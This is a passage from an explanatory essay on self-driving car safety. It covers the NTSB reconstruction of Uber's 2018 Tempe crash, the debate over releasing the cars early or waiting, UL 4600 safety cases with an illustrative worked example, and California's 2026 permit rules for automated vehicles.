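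Tatarevic thought the company could have answered everything in a day. Robohub argued that a small startup whose product relied entirely on machine learning could not answer many of the questions, and that the letter would discourage the industry. Both had a point. A company about to sell a device should have an installation manual, but explaining why a learned system is safe in given conditions was hard for anyone, as the engineers who tried to apply ISO 26262 had found. In software practice, that difficulty is a reason to release the product and see how it performs, but NHTSA treated it as a reason to wait.

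In December, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. Twenty other companies had one (The Drive, *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*). On the day the service began, the California DMV ordered Uber to stop. Uber refused, arguing that the rules covered only fully autonomous cars and that its own were closer to ordinary driver assistance (Reed 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*). A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took them off the road.

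Uber's argument was weak, because a test driver's presence does not turn a prototype robotaxi into driver assistance. A permit would also have required Uber to report its disengagements. The DMV invited the company to apply for a permit, but Uber said it was looking at where else it could send the cars, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016). Arizona, where Uber also tested, did not require an application.

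### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The modified Volvo XC90 was travelling at about 44 mph under software control, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

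| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
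| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around it |

The system reported no sensor or software failures. It predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore did not track the "vehicle", the "bicycle" and the "unknown object" as one object moving steadily across the road. The design also did not allow for pedestrians who intend to cross away from a crossing. Uber knew that people did this, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

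The software had done what its designers specified. In SOTIF terms, the missing behaviour was a functional insufficiency.

Uber had also designed the software to wait one second before responding if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking too abruptly. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, although the software did not alert her. If the danger remained, the car then braked hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. In Tempe the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

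In a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, braking at a constant 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only a little. The software also needed to detect the danger sooner or brake more abruptly.

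Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented Herzberg's death, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent track test, a standard XC90 also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a great deal. No federal standard required Uber to leave the Volvo system on.

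### One operator and no safety department

Avoiding the crash now depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

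Test drivers tend to become complacent as the software improves, and Uber had removed one safeguard against this. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to log events on a laptop. It then gave the driver a tablet for logging and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Cruise still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had a camera pointing at each operator, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use in the 11 months to February 2018, and dismissed nine of them.

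The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed safety. The order of the causes is debatable, since the NTSB itself considered the operator's distraction a typical effect of monitoring automation.

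Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, warned seven executives and lawyers about much of this in an email that The Information later revealed. BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* quotes his complaint that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Miller blamed both the technology and badly trained operators, and said that incident logs went unread for days or weeks. He recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately.

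According to the NTSB, Uber's records show only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, most caused by other drivers hitting the test car. Miller's figure is hard to reconcile with those records unless he also counted minor damage and manual driving. Miller later worked for a competitor, but he was still at Uber when he wrote the email.

If Miller was right about the logs, Uber was also failing by the software industry's standards. Releasing early only works if somebody reads the measurements and acts on them. The Tempe crash is therefore stronger evidence against learning from the road without safeguards or follow-up than against learning from the road in general.

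### What does waiting cost?

Software developers had good reasons to be impatient. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) points out that safety standards lag behind research because they record the best available practice. In 2016, a company that wanted an ISO standard on SOTIF for driverless cars would have had to wait until 2022. Frequent updates can also improve safety. *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (2018), a research review, mentions cars among the systems that may need continuous deployment to stay safe through changes in the things they interact with. Uber's repairs show how quickly software can improve. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its September 2018 software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

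Some safety engineers also thought that their colleagues underestimated field data. When RAND published its mileage calculation, Ellims (2016) replied on a system safety mailing list, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, that 100 million miles was only 2,000 miles for each of Tesla's roughly 50,000 cars with Autopilot. He added that Google claimed to simulate 3 million miles a day. He thought the volume of testing might not be a problem if developers added functions gradually, although covering every possible situation might be.

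But Autopilot's miles, like Google's test miles, depended on human supervision. Simulated miles are only as informative as the simulator is accurate. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart in simulation and then on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory, its vision software often classified a printed picture of a car as a bed. The cart also could not speed up again after a brake command until it had stopped completely. Neither problem had appeared in simulation. This was a small project built from off-the-shelf parts, and Google's simulator was surely better, but a developer still has to show how much better its simulator is.

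In 2017, RAND itself made the most ambitious argument for early release. It compared releasing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In its model, the earlier release saved more lives in the long run.

In 2018, 36,560 people died on American roads, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate. If automated cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year. At 90% safer, they would prevent about 3,300. The direct benefit of the first cars is therefore fairly small, and the argument depends more on whether releasing them leads to the better ones sooner. Each year gained would save about 2,900 more lives.

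Safety engineers can reply that nobody would know whether the first cars were 10% safer. RAND had earlier calculated that showing even a 20% improvement in the death rate takes 11 billion miles. A regulator who tried to follow the policy might approve cars that were 10% more dangerous. Supporters of early release can answer that developers could repair or withdraw such cars, while human drivers will keep making the same mistakes. That answer is reasonable if the developer notices the problem quickly and few people are harmed first, but a 10% rise in deaths would take a long time to show up in the statistics.

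In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA disputes the assumption that removing drivers removes their errors. She objects to the popular claim that human drivers cause 94% of crashes, because NHTSA's figure referred to the last event in a chain that might also include bad lighting or poor road design. Automation also introduces new errors, which programmers make long before the crash. She still calls it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause, and wants closer government oversight instead.

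Road trials also put pedestrians at risk without their agreement, and Herzberg did not benefit from Uber's testing. Bloomfield and colleagues say that relying only on road trials is not generally considered ethical or responsible without some reasonable assurance of safety beforehand.

RAND's argument concerns cars that are already safer than human drivers, so it does not cover Uber's tests in any case. According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller wrote in the email that Uber's operators had to take over every one to three miles. Faster learning might have justified putting more of Uber's cars on the road, but they still needed attentive people inside them. A second operator would have cost money and limited the size of the fleet, but Uber could still have collected data.

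### Where the practices merged

Engineers had begun to combine the two practices before the crash. Steghöfer and colleagues describe two adaptations of Scrum, a popular agile method that divides work into short "sprints". In SafeScrum, developers update the list of hazards and the safety case during the sprints. In R-Scrum, which grew out of practice at a single software company, every sprint includes a quality audit. Both methods involve assessors during development. But they were designed for one team, while dozens of teams build a car. They also treat the whole product as safety-critical, which adds needless work on the parts that are not.

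Companies also hired safety specialists. After the Tempe crash, Uber recruited a manager from aviation safety and began to build a safety management system (SMS). An SMS is the set of rules, roles and checks an organisation uses to find and control risk throughout a product's life. It suits a company that keeps changing its software because it requires continual checks on whether the existing safeguards still work.

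By 2026 testing had become a mixture of both traditions. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in Europe and Asia. Nearly all described testing in stages, starting with software models and gradually adding the real software, the hardware and finally the complete vehicle. This resembles the right arm of the V, but teams go back to earlier stages as the software changes, and they replay or rebuild scenes from recorded drives. They plan tests around the evidence they need rather than in a fixed sequence. The sample leans towards large car makers and includes nobody based in the United States, so it provides little evidence about how the American robotaxi companies work.

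The practitioners still had trouble deciding when they had enough evidence. Standards give them limited help. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) found that safety standards still relatively rarely included assurance based on data. Frequent updates make the decision harder because each one can need millions of clean miles, as Zhao and colleagues calculated. A company that releases new software every few weeks cannot drive that far each time, so it has to rely on simulation and repeated tests. Song's interviewees were not confident that their simulators matched real driving or that their scenarios covered enough of it.

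## What does UL 4600 require of a safety case?

UL 4600 requires developers to set out the whole argument that their car is acceptably safe, and it includes hundreds of pages of things the argument might have missed. It doesn't give a number for how much evidence is enough, which the practitioners Song interviewed had trouble deciding.

### Three editions

The project began a month after the Tempe crash. On 26 April 2018, Mike Wagner spoke at an event held by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American non-profit that publishes safety standards. Wagner ran the safety company Edge Case Research and had co-written the 2016 paper on the V-model with Koopman. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a UL manager then began talking to Wagner about a standard for self-driving cars, and Koopman became the standard's lead technical contributor.

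UL published the 281-page standard on 1 April 2020. The 31-member panel that approved it included people from developers and suppliers such as Uber, Argo AI, Aurora and Intel, as well as from an insurer, a consumer group, universities and the US Department of Transportation. The panel was therefore more mixed than the group of eleven companies behind *Safety First for Automated Driving*.

The second edition came out on 15 March 2022. Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists revised requirements for safety cases, risks, assessment, sensors and object tracking, and a new requirement that occupants must always be able to get out safely on demand. UL had also started work on a separate standard for lorries, but the panel decided that lorries were not different enough from cars to need one. The third edition covers them with examples specific to trucking, according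 to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

UL had expected to update the standard about once a year, but the American National Standards Institute's listing for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) still shows the third edition as the latest. Engineers still use the standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), for example, combines it with the ISO specification that grew out of the eleven companies' white paper.

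### An argument, not a driving test

"We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman told Mobility Engineering about UL 4600. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety, sets no acceptable level of risk and mandates no technology, so a developer can build a car with or without lidar. Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) adds that developers don't have to follow the V-model. They must keep a log of hazards, for example, but can use any reasonable method to find them. They can also use ISO 26262 and SOTIF work as part of the safety case.

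A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. In a presentation on the standard, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) matched each with a question: "What does safe mean?" for claims, "Why do we think it's safe?" for arguments, and "Where's the data?" for evidence. The argument is the easiest to leave out. A company might claim that its car detects pedestrians at night and point to 1,000 successful test runs, without explaining why the test conditions resemble those on the streets where the car will drive.

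*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces this structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described in the 1950s how people support conclusions they cannot prove. Evidence makes such a conclusion more probable but never certain, so a good argument also includes the exceptions that could make the conclusion false. Hawkins recommends separating arguments about risk from arguments about confidence in the evidence. For example, "the car stops within 30 metres" is about risk, while "a qualified technician calibrated the measuring equipment" is about confidence. When writers mix the two, the case grows long and readers lose track of why the system is supposed to be safe.

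Under UL 4600, the safety case must cover the vehicle and anything else that safety depends on, such as maintenance, maps and route-planning software in the cloud. The standard does not cover how well people supervise or operate the car. UL (2023) excludes road testing to the extent that safety depends on a test driver, and it does not cover whether a remote operator can drive safely. The standard came after the Tempe crash, but it leaves out whether one operator could reliably watch the road.

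### "Did you think of that?"

Most of the standard consists of lists of prompts, which are topics for developers to consider under each requirement. UL grades each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The topics include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. Developers don't have to address topics irrelevant to their vehicle. UL does not consider the lists exhaustive, so developers should add any topics that are missing.

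The car also doesn't have to handle every situation. In one of UL's examples, a car is the first to arrive at a farm field being used for extra event parking, among cows and hay bales. The developer can exclude such fields from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. In another example, a car that isn't designed for snow might still encounter an unexpected snowfall during a trip, so the safety case has to show that it can stop in its lane in the snow. The developer also needs evidence that snow is rare enough where the car operates for an occasional stop in a traffic lane to be an acceptable risk.

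The standard also warns of common mistakes. Koopman and two colleagues had collected some the year before in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019):

- An emergency stop button sends its signal through the main driving computer, so a fault in that computer can disable the button too.
- Two programs plan a way around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, and the car averages them and drives straight into it.
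- A network learns from a coincidence in its training data that shirt colour predicts who will step into the road. The testers never vary shirt colour because it wouldn't occur to them that it mattered.

The lists work well for keeping engineers from overlooking something that other engineers already know. They work less well for dangers that nobody has encountered, which are known in SOTIF as Area 3.

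The development team assesses the technical content of the finished safety case. An independent assessor then audits the case, mainly to check that it is complete and that each claim can be traced to its support. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the independent assessor can be an employee of the developer, though Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm.

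### Indicators that reopen the case

Developers have to keep testing the argument once the car is in service, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to find out why and correct the car, the argument or both.

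By this definition, "camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" is not an SPI, because it has no threshold and whether 1% is good enough depends on what the other sensors detect. Smooth cornering isn't an SPI either, unless the safety case relies on it. Both collisions and earlier signs of trouble, such as one sensor's missed detections or the number of maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs, can serve as SPIs.

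A single event does not always refute a claim. Suppose the case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, and a car has one. That incident might fall within the allowed rate or be part of a trend, and only the record of the whole fleet can show which. An SPI therefore differs from the safety monitor that Koopman and Wagner proposed in 2016, which checks each action of one car as it drives.

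Koopman and Widen see this as an advantage over ISO 21448, because UL 4600 allows for the possibility that the developer's judgement at release was wrong. Koopman helped write UL 4600, so he is not neutral, but the requirement to attach measurements to specific claims does make it harder to collect field data and then ignore it.

### A worked example: pedestrians at night

The following safety case is an illustration with invented numbers. A robotaxi with a camera and a lidar drives in one city at up to 50 km/h. An "encounter" is any occasion when a pedestrian crosses, or is about to cross, in front of the robotaxi.

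| Part of the case | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | At night, the car fails to yield in no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters. | The three subclaims below |
| Subclaim 1 | It detects the pedestrian from at least 40 metres away, with no more than 1 failure in 20,000. | Night drives checked by hand, and track tests with dummies |
| Subclaim 2 | It recognises that she may cross, with no more than 1 failure in 40,000. | Replays of recorded crossings, including people crossing away from marked crossings |
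| Subclaim 3 | It then slows or stops in time, with no more than 1 failure in 40,000. | Braking tests, and ISO 26262 work on the brakes |
| Assumptions | The road allows braking at 5 m/s², staff clean the sensors every evening, and the pedestrians in the tests resemble those in the city. | Weather records, cleaning logs and street surveys |

The limits in the subclaims add up to the 1 in 10,000 in the main claim. The developers got the 40 metres by adding a margin to the stopping distance, which is about 26 metres for a car that is travelling at 50 km/h, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 5 m/s².

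In the tests, the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the lidar misses 1 in 200. The developers multiply these rates and conclude that both sensors miss the same person once in 20,000 encounters, which just meets the limit.

A colleague objects that the multiplication is valid only if the two sensors fail independently. Hawkins calls this an undercutting challenge, because it casts doubt on the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that the claim is false. The team therefore tests the car on rainy nights. It finds that 2% of encounters involve somebody in dark clothes in the rain, and in 6% of those encounters both sensors miss the person. That is 0.12% of all encounters, or about 1 in 830, which is 24 times the limit. The colleague now has a rebuttal, which is direct evidence that the claim is false.

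The developers add a thermal camera. It detects all but 1 in 30 of the people the other sensors miss, so the failure rate falls to about 1 in 25,000. They could have excluded rainy nights from the ODD instead, but then they would have had to explain what the car does when rain starts mid-trip.

For the SPI, they count late detections, in which the car first detects a pedestrian at less than 40 metres although she was in view earlier. Software can find these by replaying the recordings, but it will not find people the car never detected, so staff also have to check some recordings by hand. The threshold is 1 in 20,000 encounters, as in subclaim 1. With 350,000 night-time encounters a week, this allows the fleet about 17 late detections a week.

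In one stormy week in November it has 40, which is far too many to be chance. Most of them involve people holding umbrellas low against the wind. The umbrellas hide their body heat from the thermal camera, and none of the test dummies carried an umbrella. The car has not hit anybody, but subclaim 1 is false, and the main claim has lost part of its support. The developers might take the cars off the road on wet nights until they have fixed the problem and tested the fix.

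An assessor could check all of this reasoning and still not know whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough. The developers would need a further argument about how often a failure to yield injures somebody, and UL 4600 does not set an acceptable rate.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, began studying safety cases after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, when many people proposed them for American offshore drilling. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) argued against basing American regulation on them. Her main worry was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will mostly find reasons why it is, and reviewers can do the same.

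Leveson preferred rules that prescribe what developers must do. She argued on the system safety mailing list that a required process isn't open to this bias because the developer doesn't choose which information to give the regulator (Leveson, 2014). The day before, in the same discussion, safety practitioner Tracy White had pointed out that "it's safe because we did x,y,z" does not explain why x, y and z were enough for that particular project.

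White's point is especially strong for self-driving cars. Leveson wanted prescriptive rules based on historical precedent, but there was little precedent for a learned driver, and many of the methods in ISO 26262 don't apply to one. But this only shows that a fixed list of methods is inadequate, and the people writing the safety case can still be biased.

The strength of this bias in practice is uncertain. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, on the same mailing list, knew companies that submitted identical evidence to aviation authorities and to safety-case assessors, and saw no systematic bias among the assessors. But *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that an unbiased case is extremely difficult or even impossible to write. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who study safety cases, reject some criticisms of them,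 such as the idea that companies only write them at the end of development, but accept that the criticism about bias is credible.

UL 4600 partly addresses the objection. The prompts make developers think about failures they might prefer to ignore, and the SPIs can later prove the developers wrong. But developers still write the response to each prompt and choose most of the thresholds. Hawkins also suggests stopping after each layer of the argument to look for reasons it could be wrong before building the next. A developer could do this under UL 4600, since the standard leaves the method open.

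Leveson also doubted that regulators could judge such varied arguments. Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, she noted, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Wilkinson, who had helped to set up the British and Australian systems, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that both guard against confirmation bias through rigorous challenge by a strong regulator. But this reply supports Leveson's practical point, because a government that requires safety cases must also pay for people capable of challenging them.

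They also disagreed about how well safety cases work. Leveson noted that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without them. Wilkinson answered that one navy with a few classes of submarine can write detailed rules more easily than a regulator overseeing many companies and many kinds of oil rig. Self-driving cars seem more like the oil rigs, because their sensors and software vary. Leveson had also written that offshore drilling had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, but Wilkinson could find no source for this claim. Both acknowledged that there were few rigorous studies. Wilkinson cited a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that safety cases improved how hazards were identified and controlled, though that is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents.

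### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Nimrod had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years to write and cost over £400,000, according to extracts from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

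Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, the report of that inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and it missed the key dangers. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he wrote that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. A developer with millions of uneventful test miles could easily make the same mistake.

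Leveson has used the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture". In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, she writes that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave criticised "paper safety", but he also concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted to reform safety cases, and Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* recounts his proposals to rename them "Risk Cases" and have them written in-house. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, and the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for British military aviation, now covers the pitfalls of the Nimrod safety case.

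Risktec notes that earlier incidents should have served as a warning. UL 4600's SPIs would have been useful here, since one on fuel leaks might have turned those incidents into evidence that a claim was false. But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and still missed the danger. UL 4600's independent assessor could fail in the same way, especially one who mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, because a false claim can be traceable to poor evidence.

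### Who decides, and who can look?

UL 4600 leaves developers free to define "safe", and for good reason. A panel that includes the companies has no obvious right to decide how much risk the public should accept. A developer that has to write down and defend a definition is also easier to challenge than one that only says its cars are safe. But, as with SOTIF, two companies can both conform while accepting very different risks.

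Written definitions only help if somebody outside the company can read them, and UL 4600 doesn't require a developer to publish the safety case. The assessor's report covers how well the case meets the standard without revealing its contents. The company doesn't have to announce that it conforms, either. Koopman said in 2020 that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

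Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their designs, and they might write less candidly about weaknesses if competitors and lawyers could read everything. They could still publish their main claims, thresholds and safety performance indicator (SPI) results without revealing how the software works. Koopman (2024) has since listed withheld information and the lack of required independent technical oversight among the industry's problems, and recommended that companies state their release criteria in advance. UL 4600 does not solve the problem of withheld information, and only the company or a regulator can decide to open the safety case to others.

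### More than a low total of harm

Koopman now also thinks the definitions in UL 4600 are too narrow. In the standard, a car is safe if its overall risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen argue that people can reasonably object to a pattern of harm even when the total is low, as in the school-bus example.

One of their hypothetical cases is a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 20 of them pedestrians. Automated cars reduce the total to 50, but 40 of those are pedestrians. Deaths among everybody else fall from 80 to 10, so people inside cars get all of the benefit. Pedestrians could reasonably refuse to call these cars safe, even though total deaths have halved.

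Koopman and Widen propose that a car is acceptably safe only if it meets a whole set of constraints. One would limit total harm. Others could limit the risk to particular groups, or require the car to obey traffic law even if breaking it would prevent some crashes. For example, a car that rolled through stop signs might avoid some rear-end collisions, but they would still expect it to stop. They would also expect a robotaxi to move out of the way of a fire engine with its siren on, even if the robotaxi's software calculated no risk of a collision. In a later talk, *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) described the change as satisfying many constraints instead of optimising risk.

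Constraints are easier to write down than the full effects of a car on a city. They would cover the blocked fire engines in San Francisco, which crash counts leave out. But constraints can conflict, since making room for a fire engine sometimes means breaking an ordinary traffic rule, and somebody has to decide which constraint takes priority. They can also lead to more deaths. If the only way to protect the 40 pedestrians were to keep the automated cars off the road, 50 more people would die each year. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that constraints might reduce a system's net benefits, or possibly even its net safety, and they leave setting the constraints to stakeholders, including those who might be harmed.

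They hoped UL 4600 would adopt their definitions, but published them in 2024, a year after the standard's latest edition. Because UL 4600 lets developers define "safe" as they like, a developer can already use these definitions, or can choose a simple comparison with human drivers instead.

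## What do regulators now ask developers to prove?

UL 4600 leaves companies and regulators to decide whether anyone outside the company sees the safety case, and for years American federal regulators did not require one. In 2017 guidance, NHTSA invited developers to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" on twelve topics, such as the ODD and cybersecurity. NHTSA did not approve the assessments that companies published. Many were so general that a reader might learn that a developer tested its software in simulation, but not what result would have made it delay a release.

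Federal law protects the public against "unreasonable risk", but mostly after a car is on the road. Car makers themselves certify that new models meet the federal safety standards, none of which measures how well software drives. To force a recall later, NHTSA has to show that there is a defect. California's rules of 28 April 2026 instead require the developer to argue that the risk is not unreasonable before it can even test on public roads.

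### California's fourteen elements

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a safety case to show that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The last phrase would cover a car that drags somebody it has already hit, as Cruise's did. The developer has to describe its evidence on functional safety, SOTIF, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. It also has to address 14 elements, which fall roughly into four groups:

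- **Use:** the intended service, the ODD and the prevention of misuse.
- **Vehicle:** the system's design, its integration into the base vehicle, testing, communication with people, and cybersecurity.
- **Organisation:** the safety management system (SMS), fleet maintenance and remote assistance.
- **Emergencies:** incident investigation, the response to a crash, and dealings with police and firefighters.

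A company that tests only with safety drivers can leave out four of these: the ODD, misuse, remote assistance and emergency services.

The rules ask for more precise information about the connection used for remote assistance than about the search for unknown dangers. The developer must give the average and maximum delay in the connection between the car and the human assistant, and describe how it tested whether its operations can tolerate the delay. But the section on testing only "may include" how the tests cover known and unknown dangerous scenarios, which are Areas 2 and 3 in SOTIF. The developer must still describe its evidence on SOTIF elsewhere.

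According to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the California DMV took the 14 elements from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. It did not make any one safety standard compulsory, explaining that no single standard covers everything and that several recognised approaches exist. Developers must instead say which standards and methods they used. One company could organise its case around UL 4600 and another around ISO/TS 5083. This avoids tying the law to documents that ISO and UL keep revising. It also means the DMV's reviewers have to judge a different kind of argument each time, which was one of Leveson's objections to safety cases.

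A developer needs separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. The DMV has ten business days to tell an applicant whether any documents are missing. It then reviews the contents, with no fixed deadline, and must refuse a testing permit if the company fails to correct a deficiency in a reasonable time. The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxi companies, and the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that the commission's separate requirements have not changed.

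### Why keep the test miles?

California still requires test miles as well as a safety case. Light vehicles need 50,000 miles in each test phase, and vehicles over 10,000 pounds need 500,000. Vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000.

The California DMV based the 50,000-mile minimum on the test records of companies that had already received driverless permits, and the 500,000-mile minimum on truck testing in other states. It did not derive either from a target crash rate, so meeting the minimum shows only that a new applicant has about as much experience as earlier ones had. Driving 50,000 miles without a reported crash proves little, because by RAND's figures average human drivers would do so about nine times in ten.

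The DMV says that it will not rely on the mileage minimums alone, but that they ensure a "sufficient evidence base", which makes sense for events much more common than crashes. Developers must drive these miles throughout the intended ODD and report collisions and hard braking. When testing with a safety driver, they also report system failures, which replaces the old disengagement reports. When testing without a driver, they report each time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it. If a safety case claims that this happens at most once in 20,000 miles, reviewers would expect no more than two or three cases in 50,000 miles. If the company reports 15, the claim is almost certainly false.

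Truck developers can drive up to 400,000 miles of each 500,000-mile minimum in other states, if the conditions are comparable. Developers of light vehicles must drive all their minimum miles in California, because the DMV considers places like San Francisco too complex for miles driven elsewhere to count.

A company with a driverless permit must also drive more miles, usually 25,000 for a light vehicle, before it makes certain changes, such as expanding to a new area or raising the car's top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The DMV's list of these changes doesn't include new driving software. The application records the software version, but the DMV says this "acts only as a marker in time" because versions change often. California therefore lets the developer decide whether an update needs the millions of clean miles that Zhao and colleagues calculated, or whether other evidence is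 enough.

### What the DMV gets to see

The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 would have required a complete safety case with the evidence, and safety performance indicators (SPIs) for the core elements. After comments from the industry and others, the DMV asked only for a "comprehensive description" of the case and the evidence. The adopted definition of a safety case does not mention SPIs.

The California DMV reasoned, correctly, that the full evidence might be "highly technical and voluminous". But in the earlier example of the robotaxi at night, the developers assumed that the camera and lidar failed independently. A description could accurately report both sensors' error rates and the combined figure, yet omit that nobody had tested both sensors in the rain. The DMV can ask for more information about an application, but its reviewers have to know what to ask for.

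The DMV also dropped a rule that developers must send it a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. Companies had objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. Developers now submit a description when they apply for, renew or modify a permit, or when the DMV requests one. Testing permits last two years, so a developer could learn that an important claim was false, as in the umbrella example, and not have to send the DMV a new description until its next application. The DMV might find out sooner if the problem causes collisions or other events that must be reported.

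When the DMV asks about an incident, the developer must reply in good faith within a "reasonable time". The draft had set default deadlines of 72 hours for preliminary information and ten days for a fuller answer. The DMV can still demand a faster reply in serious cases.

California lets the DMV see a company's safety case but doesn't give the public access to it. Outside experts may help the DMV with its review, but they must keep the company's confidential information secret, and the state's public records law protects trade secrets.

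The rules are stricter about response times, which officials can measure. Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an order. The California DMV announced when it adopted the rules that it can also limit a fleet's size, speed, location or operation in bad weather. If automated cars have blocked a city's fire engines, these powers may help the city more than a well-argued safety case would.

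### One UN framework, two legal instruments

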